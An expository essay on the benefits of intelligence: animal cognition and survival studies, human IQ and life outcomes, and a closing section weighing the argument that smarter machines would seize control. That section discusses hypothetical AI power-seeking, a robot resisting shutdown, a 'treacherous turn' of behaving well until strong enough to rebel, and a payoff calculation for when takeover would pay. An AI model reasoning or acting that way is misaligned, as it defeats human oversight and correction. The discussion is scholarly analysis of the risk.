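Mountain chickadees, small birds that hide food and need to find it again in winter, show one of the clearest benefits of better memory. The biologist Vladimir Pravosudov and his colleagues test their memory with feeders that recognise each bird by an electronic tag and give it food at only one location. Birds that did better on the test were more likely to survive the winter. This kind of memory is highly heritable, and birds from populations that face harsher winters remember better even when researchers raise them from chicks in the same conditions as other birds. But a chickadee's memory for places is closely tied to how it gets food, so these results aren't strong evidence that general intelligence would help a bird that doesn't store food.

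Claudia Fichtel and her colleagues gave 198 wild grey mouse lemurs, tiny primates from Madagascar, four cognitive tests and two personality tests. Lemurs with better cognitive scores lived longer. Heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones also lived longer, though the exploratory lemurs tended to score worse on the cognitive tests. A lemur may therefore do equally well by gathering accurate information or by covering more ground.

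Audrey Maille and Carsten Schradin found that survival in African striped mice was linked to spatial memory and reaction time. Biologists define cognition broadly enough to include both, but a mouse that reacts quickly to a hawk isn't necessarily intelligent. Some of the positive results in reviews may therefore reflect traits that most people wouldn't call intelligence.

Pheasants are the best-known exception. In *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues tested chicks in captivity before releasing them. The chicks first learned which of two cues led to food, and then the researchers switched the cues. Chicks that were slow to change their behaviour survived longer in the wild.

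This result is puzzling because biologists usually treat quick switching as a sign of flexibility. Sol and his colleagues suggest that a chick may be slow to switch because it learned the first rule so firmly. If young pheasants survive by quickly forming strong associations, the slow switchers may have been better at the kind of learning that mattered. Alternatively, flexible chicks may use more energy, as the flies seem to, but the researchers didn't measure this.

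Bumblebees show a pattern closer to the flies'. In 2017, Lisa Evans, Karen Smith and Nigel Raine tested how quickly 85 workers learned and then recorded all the food they collected outdoors. Fast and slow learners brought back food at similar rates, but the fast learners foraged for fewer days, so they collected less over their lives.

### What field studies miss

Most field researchers are in a similar position. Sol and his colleagues note that field studies typically last two or three years, less time than many of the animals live. None of the studies of reproduction in Madden's review measured an animal's total contribution to later generations. At best they counted the young that reached independence in a single year.

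Partial measures of fitness can be misleading. Female great tits that solved a problem to get food laid more eggs than other females, but they were more likely to desert their nests, so they gained little or nothing overall. Male New Zealand robins with better spatial memories raised more young from each nesting attempt, but not over the whole season. In female baboons, by contrast, the length of reproductive life explains about half the variation in lifetime fitness, so a study that recorded only survival would capture much of that variation. This may partly explain why cognition predicts survival more often than reproduction. After allowing for other differences between studies, Madden and his colleagues estimated that a test had a 43% chance of finding a significant relationship between cognition and survival, but only a 9% chance for cognition and reproduction.

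Field studies can also miss a benefit of intelligence when every animal studied shares it. If all the crows in a wood are clever enough to find food in winter, differences in intelligence between them may not affect which ones survive, even though they would all starve without that intelligence. Sol and his colleagues expect benefits to be easier to detect when conditions change suddenly, such as when people release animals into a new region.

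In social species, the benefits may also spread beyond the clever individual. If one elephant remembers where to find water in a drought, the whole herd drinks. Her memory may save many lives without giving her more offspring than the others, so a study comparing herd members would not detect the benefit.

Even a clear link between cognition and fitness might not come from the animal's genes, and natural selection can't improve a trait that parents don't pass on, however useful it is. Well-fed chicks may grow into adults that are both healthier and better at learning, so the benefits of a good territory can look like benefits of intelligence. In Australian magpies, birds with higher general cognitive scores had more reproductive success, but researchers found no significant evidence of heritable differences in learning.

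### Brain size and survival across species

Comparisons between species can reveal benefits that all members of a species share. In 2007, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that bird species with larger brains for their body size had lower adult mortality in the wild. Kotrschal and colleagues cite other comparisons in which large-brained birds, mammals and reptiles were more likely to establish themselves after people introduced them to a new place, though fishes showed no such pattern.

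These comparisons fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains help animals cope with unfamiliar problems by changing their behaviour. Bird species that often invent new ways of feeding have been less likely to go extinct when people alter their habitats. Birds that stay in strongly seasonal places all year have tended to evolve larger brains. Birds that migrate to escape the winter have tended to evolve smaller ones, since they leave before the food runs out and have less need to work out how to find more.

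But brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and large-brained species also tend to mature late, have few young and live a long time. A large brain may help an animal live longer, or large brains may have evolved in long-lived animals because they have more time to use what they learn. Researchers can test behaviour directly instead, though it is hard to design a test that is equally fair to a parrot and a duck. One solution is to test species that live side by side. In Barbados, grackles and bullfinches solved problems better than pigeons and doves that fed in the same places, and they also have larger brains for their size.

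In 2016, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and his colleagues compared 474 mammal species and found that those with larger brains for their body size were more vulnerable to extinction. Across all the species together, brain size had no direct effect on vulnerability. The added risk came from the longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters of larger-brained species, which all slow reproduction.

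This is compatible with the finding about birds, because long-lived individuals can belong to a fragile species. Suppose one species loses 40% of its adults each year and can replace up to 60%, while another loses only 5% but can replace no more than 8%. If hunters kill another 10% of each, the short-lived species can still replace its losses. The long-lived species loses 15% a year and replaces 8%, so its population halves in about ten years, even though its adults are still much less likely to die in any given year than those of the other species.

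The mammal comparison is also a suitable test of Gregg's and Chomsky's worries about intelligence, but it supports them only partly. It suggests that a large brain can make a species more vulnerable by slowing its reproduction, whereas Gregg and Chomsky fear that intelligent animals harm themselves. The threats are also mostly recent and human-made, such as hunting with guns and clearing forests for farmland. Most of the large differences in brain size between species evolved millions of years earlier, as Sol and colleagues point out, so a list of today's endangered mammals can't show whether larger brains helped or harmed the ancestors that first evolved them.

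## Intelligence and how human lives go

Researchers have given intelligence tests to large groups of people in childhood or youth and followed them into old age, recording their incomes, illnesses, moods and children. People who score higher tend to live longer and earn more. They are at most slightly happier, and whether they have more children seems to depend on their sex and on where and when they live.

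### What a test score can show

On 4 June 1947, nearly every eleven-year-old at school in Scotland took the same test. It lasted 45 minutes and had 71 questions on verbal and non-verbal reasoning. Researchers usually convert scores on such tests to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On this scale, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

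People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tasks have in common general intelligence. Intelligence tests present ready-made problems in a quiet room, so they capture only part of the ability to reach goals in many kinds of situation. But they measure something lasting, because people who outscore their classmates at eleven usually still outscore them in old age.

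A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the correlation between test scores and income were 0.3, scores would account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in income. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score would earn more about 60% of the time. A correlation that size matters a good deal across a population, but it is a poor way to predict any one person's income.

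Higher scorers may also do better for reasons other than their intelligence. Rich parents can give a child both a better education and a useful inheritance, and a childhood illness might lower a test score and shorten a life. Researchers can adjust for family background or compare brothers who grew up together, but they have to be careful about adjusting for things that happen later. If intelligence helps people quit smoking, comparing only people who smoke the same amount hides part of its benefit.

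### Survival

*Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) traced 65,765 of the Scottish children until 2015, when the survivors were 79. By then 25,979 had died. The table shows how much lower the death rate was for each extra 15 points, after allowing for age and sex.

| Cause of death | Lower by |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 28% |
| Coronary heart disease | 25% |
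| Stroke | 24% |
| Injury | 19% |
| Smoking-related cancers | 18% |
| Digestive disease | 18% |
| Dementia | 16% |
| Suicide | 13% (possibly chance) |
| Other cancers | 4% (possibly chance) |

*Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) found that in the same survey, the death rate from all causes was 20% lower for every 15 additional IQ points. The risk fell steadily across the whole range of scores. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so a 20% reduction is about equal to being two and a half years younger. The result also holds outside Scotland: *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a pooled analysis of 16 studies, which put the reduction at 24%.

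Family background explains little of this. Calvin and colleagues had data on the father's occupation, household crowding and school absences for a representative subsample of the children. Adjusting for these and for the child's height and disabilities weakened the links between intelligence and the various causes of death by only 10% to 26%. In a similar Scottish group, adjusting for smoking and adult social position weakened them by 16% to 58%. But intelligence could lengthen life partly by making people less likely to smoke and more likely to reach a higher social position, so the second adjustment probably removes some of the real benefit.

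The cancer results suggest that behaviour matters. Each extra 15 points went with a 25% lower rate of death from lung cancer, but with hardly any reduction in deaths from cancers unrelated to smoking. Scientists published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, when these children were about fourteen. Those who understood the evidence and acted on it had a large advantage that their grandparents could not have had.

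Another explanation is that a good test score is partly a sign of good general bodily health. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* found that reaction times predicted death from major causes about as well as IQ did. Reacting quickly requires little planning, so it is harder to attribute the whole link to good decisions. But general bodily health doesn't easily explain why the link nearly disappears for cancers unrelated to smoking.

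Gene variants provide a further check, because chance largely determines which variants a child inherits from each parent. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* reports that variants linked to intelligence predicted coronary artery disease, lung cancer and type 2 diabetes, among other conditions. Once the researchers adjusted for variants linked to education, only the association with schizophrenia remained. Intelligence may therefore protect physical health largely by keeping people in school longer. However, many of the same variants affect both intelligence and education, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

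### The test for a turning point

Many people believe that intelligence helps only up to a point, often said to be an IQ of 120, and that any more is useless or harmful. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested this using data on 48,558 people from four studies: the American youth surveys that began in 1979 and 1997, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and the British Cohort Study. It compared people's test scores from youth with their education, occupation, income, health, depression, well-being and social life many years later.

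One way to look for a turning point is to fit a curve,

y = a + bx + cx²,

where y is the outcome and x is the test score, in standard deviations above the average. If c is zero, the curve is a straight line and every extra point has the same effect. Otherwise the curve turns at x = −b/(2c). With b = 0.3 and c = −0.1, for example, an outcome would improve up to x = 1.5, an IQ of about 122, and get worse after that.

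*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* reports that a straight-line relationship with ability accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the outcome, and that most of the stronger relationships were favourable. Allowing the lines to curve accounted for an extra 0.1% on average. Nearly all the curves were either this small or did not reappear in other cohorts or later surveys. Brown and his co-authors found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping, and concluded that greater ability is "virtually never detrimental".

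This is strong evidence against a turning point at 100 or 120, where there are plenty of people to study, but weaker evidence about the very top. A representative sample of this size would include about 1,100 people who score above 130 and only about 65 who score above 145. Brown and his co-authors also treated a bend as meaningful only if it explained at least 1% of the variation, which is hard to reach when so few people are beyond the turning point. Suppose an outcome improved by 0.3 standard deviations for every 15 points up to 130, then got worse just as steeply. Allowing for that turn would explain only about 0.2% more of the variation, so they would have dismissed it.

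Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko (2025), in *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels*, made a related criticism of that standard and reanalysed the two American youth surveys with a stricter test of direction. They fitted a curve, then separate straight lines below and above its turning point. This guards against the common mistake of concluding that an outcome has changed direction when it has only levelled off.

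| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| IQ at which depression was lowest | 132 | 126 |
| IQ at which distress was lowest | 115 | 123 |

Depression and distress rose gently again above these scores, though the rise in men's distress could have been due to chance. The curves are symmetrical, so predicted depression would return to its level at an IQ of 100 only at an IQ of about 151 for women and about 163 for men. If the curves are right, very clever people are slightly more depressed than fairly clever ones but still less depressed than average.

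The curves may be wrong, however, because Czerwiński and his colleagues found a problem with the questionnaires, which asked participants how often they had felt sad, slept badly or lost their appetite. Among more intelligent people, the answers to many of these questions were less closely tied to the depression they were meant to measure. Two people with the same score may therefore not be equally depressed if one is much more intelligent. This undermines both the apparent turning points and the simpler finding that depression falls as intelligence rises.

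Better evidence for a turning point comes from how other people respond to intelligence. *Can students ever be too clever for their own good?* (Page, 2020) describes research in which John Antonakis, who studies organisations, found that leaders were most effective at an IQ of about 120. He suggests that followers may not understand someone far cleverer than they are. Czerwiński and his colleagues cite studies in which people rated potential partners most desirable at the 90th percentile of intelligence, an IQ of about 120, and less desirable above it. Unusually clever people might therefore do best in the company of others like them.

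### High scorers and high earners

The highest earners are not necessarily the most intelligent, although Brown and his co-authors found that income generally rises with intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023) describes a study of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Wages and ability were strongly related overall, but average ability stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

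These findings are compatible. A hypothetical firm has 100 very clever employees, who earn €60,000 each, and 900 others, who earn €40,000. One employee in every hundred in each group then has a stroke of luck, unrelated to ability, and earns €1 million instead. Nine of the ten millionaires come from the larger group, so the best-paid people are less clever on average than those earning €60,000. But among employees who don't get lucky, the very clever earn €20,000 more than the others, and they are just as likely as anyone to become millionaires.

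The Swedish study is therefore better evidence about whether high pay is a sign of intelligence than about whether intelligence raises pay. Studies of people at the top of the ability range suggest that greater intelligence is still useful there. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* reviews the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed exceptionally able American children for decades. Early differences in their ability predicted which of them would later obtain patents, publish research or become tenured academics.

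An overall score also leaves out differences that affect earnings. Edwards and DeYoung (2026) studied nearly 19,000 Americans from the two youth surveys in *More than General Intelligence*. Stewart-Williams, in *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, reports that technical ability, mental speed and whether people were better with numbers or words each helped predict their jobs and incomes, after allowing for general intelligence. So someone with an IQ of 110 who is good with machines may earn more than someone with an IQ of 115 who isn't.

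### Mental health and the members of a club

In 2018, Ruth Karpinski and her colleagues published a survey of 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. More than a quarter said they had a mood disorder, compared with about a tenth of Americans. The survey received wide attention as evidence that very intelligent people are prone to mental illness.

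Williams, Peyre and colleagues point out in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (2022) that Mensa members are an unusual selection of intelligent people. Parents and teachers often have a child tested because the child is having problems, and people join Mensa only if they have taken a test and want to belong to such a club.

This could produce the whole result. Suppose that 10% of very intelligent people have a mood disorder, the same as everyone else. Suppose also that 30% of those with a disorder take an intelligence test, but only 10% of those without one do, and that both groups are equally likely to join Mensa afterwards. Of 10,000 very intelligent people, 300 with a disorder and 900 without one will take the test. A quarter of Mensa's members will then have a mood disorder, even though intelligence has no effect on mental health.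 If only 7% of very intelligent people had a disorder, about 18% of members still would.

To avoid this problem, Williams and her colleagues used the UK Biobank, a research project that recruited half a million British adults aged 40 to 69 without regard to their intelligence. They compared 16,137 people who scored more than two standard deviations above the national average with 236,273 who scored within two standard deviations of it. The high scorers had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. If 10% of average scorers had general anxiety, about 7% of high scorers would. High scorers were also less likely to feel socially isolated. They were no more likely to have any other mental disorder, but they were more likely to have eczema and much more likely to be short-sighted.

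The Biobank sample is also imperfect, because its volunteers are healthier and better off than most British people. They took the tests in middle age, when illness or trauma could already have lowered some scores. High scorers reported less childhood abuse, which may explain part of their lower rate of post-traumatic stress. These weaknesses are much less serious than recruiting from a club for people with high scores, and studies of whole populations mostly agree with the Biobank results. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* found that men's risk of a diagnosis fell steadily as ability rose, with no increase among the most able. The pattern also held between brothers, so family background probably doesn't explain it.

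Bipolar disorder may be an exception. It was the one kind of illness without a strong link to lower ability in that study, and the Biobank had too few cases to show much about it. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies, one from New Zealand and one from Sweden, in which people with high ability were more likely to develop bipolar disorder but less likely to develop schizophrenia, anxiety or depression. Bipolar disorder is much rarer than anxiety or depression, so even a considerably higher risk would affect few people.

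### Happiness within and between nations

The evidence that intelligent people are happier is much weaker than the evidence that they live longer. Brown and his co-authors cite earlier findings that people with greater ability are more satisfied with their lives. But in the 1997 youth survey, Czerwiński and his colleagues found no significant link between intelligence and how happy and calm young adults said they felt. They also doubt that such answers can be compared between people of different intelligence.

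In 2012, Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi asked whether clever people are happier than those around them, and whether nations with higher average intelligence scores are happier. They found essentially no correlation among individuals but a strong one among nations.

If the benefits of intelligence were mainly positional, like a place at a selective university, clever people would be happier than their neighbours, but clever nations would not be much happier than others. Veenhoven and Choi's findings fit better with benefits that spread to other people, as when an elephant remembers where to find water and its herd can drink.

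But nations with high average scores also tend to be richer, healthier and better governed. Wealth pays for schools and nutrition, which raise test scores, and it probably makes people happier directly. Many estimates of national averages also come from small, unrepresentative samples. The comparison between nations is therefore poor evidence that intelligence causes happiness. The comparison between individuals better addresses whether intelligence benefits its possessor, and it suggests that any gain in happiness is small.

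### Who has more children

Older studies often found that people who scored higher on intelligence tests had fewer children. In 2019, Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay reported the opposite for all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 who had taken the conscription test. The pattern was stronger when they compared brothers. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than those with an IQ of about 100, while men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more.

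Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. High scorers had children later but ended up with more, mainly because so many of the lowest scorers had none. Among men who already had several children, low scorers were more likely to have another. Very low ability seems to make it hard for a man to become a father, perhaps because it affects his chances of finding a partner, while high ability makes much less difference.

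Genetic evidence from Iceland seems to contradict this. In 2017, Augustine Kong and his colleagues calculated a polygenic score for 109,120 Icelanders, adding up the small effects of many gene variants linked to staying in education. People with higher scores, especially women, had fewer children and had them later. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Kong and his colleagues thought the full genetic component of staying in education could be falling two or three times as fast, since their score captured only part of it.

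This decline is fast by evolutionary standards but very slow compared with other changes. Better schooling, nutrition and health raised intelligence test scores in many countries by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century.

The Icelandic and Scandinavian findings can both be true. The conscription studies include only men, and the genetic effect was stronger in women, who are more likely to postpone having children until they finish their education. Variants linked to education also affect traits other than intelligence, such as patience and ambition. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* confirms an earlier finding that selection on education worked in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar results from the Nordic countries and the United States. In the Wisconsin study, however, more educated people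 of both sexes had fewer children, and a genetic tendency towards education reduced the number of children only in men.

So an extra 15 IQ points could add two or three years to an Icelandic woman's life and leave her about as happy, but reduce her fitness, since she would probably have fewer children. For a Swedish man, more intelligence would probably have been good or neutral for lifespan, happiness and fitness.

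### Selection over the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA can show whether these recent patterns are typical of human history. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 people living today. They looked for gene variants that became steadily more or less common, and found far more evidence of natural selection than earlier studies had. Combinations of variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common, while variants linked to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder became rarer.

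If they are right, natural selection favoured some of the variants that now raise test scores, though not necessarily for their effect on intelligence. Nobody in the Bronze Age had years of schooling or a household income in the modern sense, and Akbari and his colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful at the time. A single variant can affect several traits, so one that raises test scores might have spread because it protected people from an infection.

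Geneticists have another reason for caution. Several studies had reported strong selection for height in northern Europe, but in 2019 two teams found that most of the evidence disappeared when they used height data from the UK Biobank. The earlier scores had picked up slight differences in ancestry between tall and short populations, which produced thousands of small errors that together looked like selection. Scores for education are even more vulnerable because they also reflect what parents do for their children. When researchers compare siblings, who share parents, these scores lose about half their predictive power. Akbari and his colleagues tried to allow for differences in ancestry, but they couldn't compare Bronze Age siblings to learn which variants affected the people who carried them.

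## The argument that a smarter machine would take control

People with high test scores tend to live longer and earn more, but they don't rule over everyone else. Most writers who expect machines to take control think machines will eventually differ from people in intelligence far more than people differ from each other.

### From Butler to Good

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machines as a form of life that began with the lever, the wedge and the pulley. He noted that machines already helped make other machines, and predicted that they would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He urged people to declare war on them at once. Butler was partly joking, and he didn't explain how machines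 would gain this supremacy.

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing made the same prediction based on intelligence. He thought that machines that could learn would soon surpass people, and that people should expect them to take control at some point (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how people might lose control in practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He took this as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

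Wiener's main worry was speed. People can correct a machine only if they understand what it is doing before it has finished. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes a second and a half to react covers 45 metres before touching the brake, too late to avoid a wall 40 metres ahead. The same thing can happen slowly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. The owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know when to. Wiener therefore thought that before starting such a machine, people should make certain its goal was the one they truly wanted, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

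This argument doesn't require machines to be more intelligent than people, and Wiener thought the brain was still far better at the higher kinds of reasoning. But he also argued that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, and that nobody could be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, though he named no examples.

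Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Today in Science History reprints the passage in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*.

Samuel's reply doesn't really answer Wiener, because the bottle factory has no will either. It ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked, faster than he can notice the mistake. Samuel also concedes a good deal when he mentions subsidiary intentions, because later writers fear precisely that a machine will derive harmful intermediate goals from harmless instructions.

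Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about the source of the danger than their exchange suggests. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified. But he admitted that computers had become much better at handling information than Wiener had once expected, and that Wiener would have been even more worried if he had foreseen this.

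I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, added the idea that machines could improve themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, but in a 1998 autobiographical note he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction".

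### The argument in four premises

The modern argument combines these ideas.

1. Machines will far exceed human intelligence.
2. Intelligence is a means to nearly any end, and so is power, so these machines will have reason to seek power and will be good at getting it.
3. Their goals will conflict with people's goals.
4. In such a conflict, the smarter side prevails.

It follows that machines will take control from people. Much of the support for these premises comes from three works: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* (2025).

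Some writers make a weaker version of the argument, which is much easier to defend but still alarming. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) assumes only that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and that some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people. It calls these premises plausible but not certain, and concludes only that people could lose power.

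### Will machines far exceed human intelligence?

Bostrom argues that the brain is probably nowhere near the limit of what is physically possible. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about 2 billion cycles a second. This suggests there is room for improvement, although a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast, because one cycle may do much less than one firing neuron.

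People can also copy a program. Suppose a company trains one that is no cleverer than a good scientist but does equally good research 50 times as fast, without rest. If the company could afford to run 100,000 copies, they would do as much work as 21 million scientists working 40 hours a week.

A simple model shows when Good's explosion would happen. Suppose each doubling of a machine's research ability requires r times as much research as the one before. A machine that has doubled its ability does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. Even an endless series of doublings would take only 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months, so the process would continue until it reached some physical limit. But if r is 3, the next two doublings take 18 and 27 months, and there is no explosion.

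The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that improvements become harder to find and that other bottlenecks slow progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they call his paper perhaps one of the two best arguments against it.

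Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion could still happen if they get harder slowly enough. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that by 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That period included roughly 20 doublings, so each required about 16% more research than the last, which would make r only 1.16. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. Experiments take time, and factories take years to build, so r could be much higher.

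The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system, whose behaviour mathematics can't adequately capture, and that a computer can run only what mathematics can capture. They think a computer will always fail in situations that differ too much from those in its training.

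Engineers might be able to build a machine that outperforms the brain even if nobody can simulate a brain, just as they built aeroplanes without being able to model a bird. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents were already crucial to AI engineering, and that this was arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

That doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith. Coding agents may do well because they trained on a lot of similar code, and running a company or a war involves many more unfamiliar situations. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines will never match people, and that claim gets harder to defend as machines learn to do more kinds of skilled work. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts on average gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Such forecasts are not very reliable, but few of these experts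 seem to think that outperforming people is impossible for AI.

### Would they seek power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear intelligent machines confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans have both, but only because natural selection gave our ancestors competitive drives as well as large brains. A machine's designers need not include such drives. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

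They are right that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things, but a machine may seek power as a means to another goal. A charity that only wants to cure a disease still looks for money, influential friends and the legal right to run trials. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

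LeCun thinks engineers would notice such behaviour and correct it, as they do other design faults. This is a good reply as long as they notice in time, but Wiener's bottle factory example shows how they might not.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that a machine might also come to value power for its own sake if gaining power repeatedly helped it earn rewards in training. A person who starts saving to buy a house may similarly end up unable to enjoy spending money. Training could have this effect, but only if gaining power usually helped the machine earn rewards in its training tasks.

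Thorstad raises a more serious objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts that power helps with many goals, but says nobody has shown that machines would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Similarly, a hungry man would benefit from more money, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank to buy food.

The theorems in Thorstad's title include results that Alexander Turner and his colleagues published in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, a robot might be able either to switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or to stay on and choose among nine others. If each outcome has a random reward, the best one is equally likely to be any of the ten, so nine times out of ten the robot does best by staying on. Turner and his colleagues proved more general versions of this, in which agents tend to do best by keeping their options open.

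Thorstad's objection applies well to this example, because staying on is very different from taking over the world. The result also depends on how one counts outcomes, and on rewards being random, whereas companies choose rewards to get useful behaviour. The theorems support the claim that some power is useful for most goals, but they provide very little evidence about how much power a real machine would seek.

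Whether seizing power is worthwhile also depends on what the machine could achieve by cooperating. Suppose it could satisfy 95% of its goals by cooperating with people and 100% by taking over, but would achieve nothing if it tried and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If cooperating would satisfy only 20% of its goals, it should try whenever its chance is above 20%. A machine that can get nearly everything it wants by cooperating, or that people could easily defeat, therefore has little reason to rebel. But as a machine becomes more capable, its chance of success may rise enough to make rebellion worthwhile. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn", because a machine that planned for it would behave well until it was strong enough to rebel.

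In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales defines power roughly as anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Machines might gain a great deal of power in this sense without people losing control, and Bales thinks more work is needed to show that people are likely to lose control in any radical way.

### Would their goals conflict with people's?

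Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any goal. A superintelligent machine's goal might be to cure cancer or only to make paperclips. If this is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't follow that bad goals are likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system is likely to acquire goals that conflict with human survival. Engineers don't write a modern system's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody fully understands what it will want in new situations. Similarly, natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food because it provided energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost none. A system that learned to please its users might end up wanting something that only resembled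 pleasing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are so many strange goals it could acquire, and so few that leave room for human beings, that the outcome would almost certainly be fatal to humanity.

The analogy is better evidence that an AI's goals would differ from what its developers intended than that the difference would be catastrophic. Most people still eat food that provides energy. AI developers can also test their systems and retrain them, whereas nobody was checking during human evolution whether people would end up drinking diet cola. On the other hand, natural selection acted over millions of years and still produced humans whose goals are very different from having as many children as possible.

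Different goals also don't always conflict. A stamp collector and a gardener can be neighbors for decades without arguing. Conflict arises when they need the same things. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives two reasons to expect conflict with machines. Some kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, so one side can gain only if another loses. And people would probably try to disable or correct a machine with the wrong goals, which would give it a reason to disempower them first. The second reason is more worrying because it applies even if the machine's goals require few resources.

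People and machines might still reach a deal. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that when both agents are powerful, they often settle into relationships other than subjugation or extermination. This is reassuring while both sides can seriously harm each other, but much less so if one becomes so powerful that it no longer gains anything from a deal.

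The argument also doesn't depend on every machine having harmful goals. If companies build 50 powerful systems, and each independently has a 2% chance of acquiring such goals, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. LeCun answers that the other systems would protect people. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter, blocking other AI systems' attempts at manipulation. But if developers train their systems in similar ways, the same fault may appear in most of them, and the assistants may share it.

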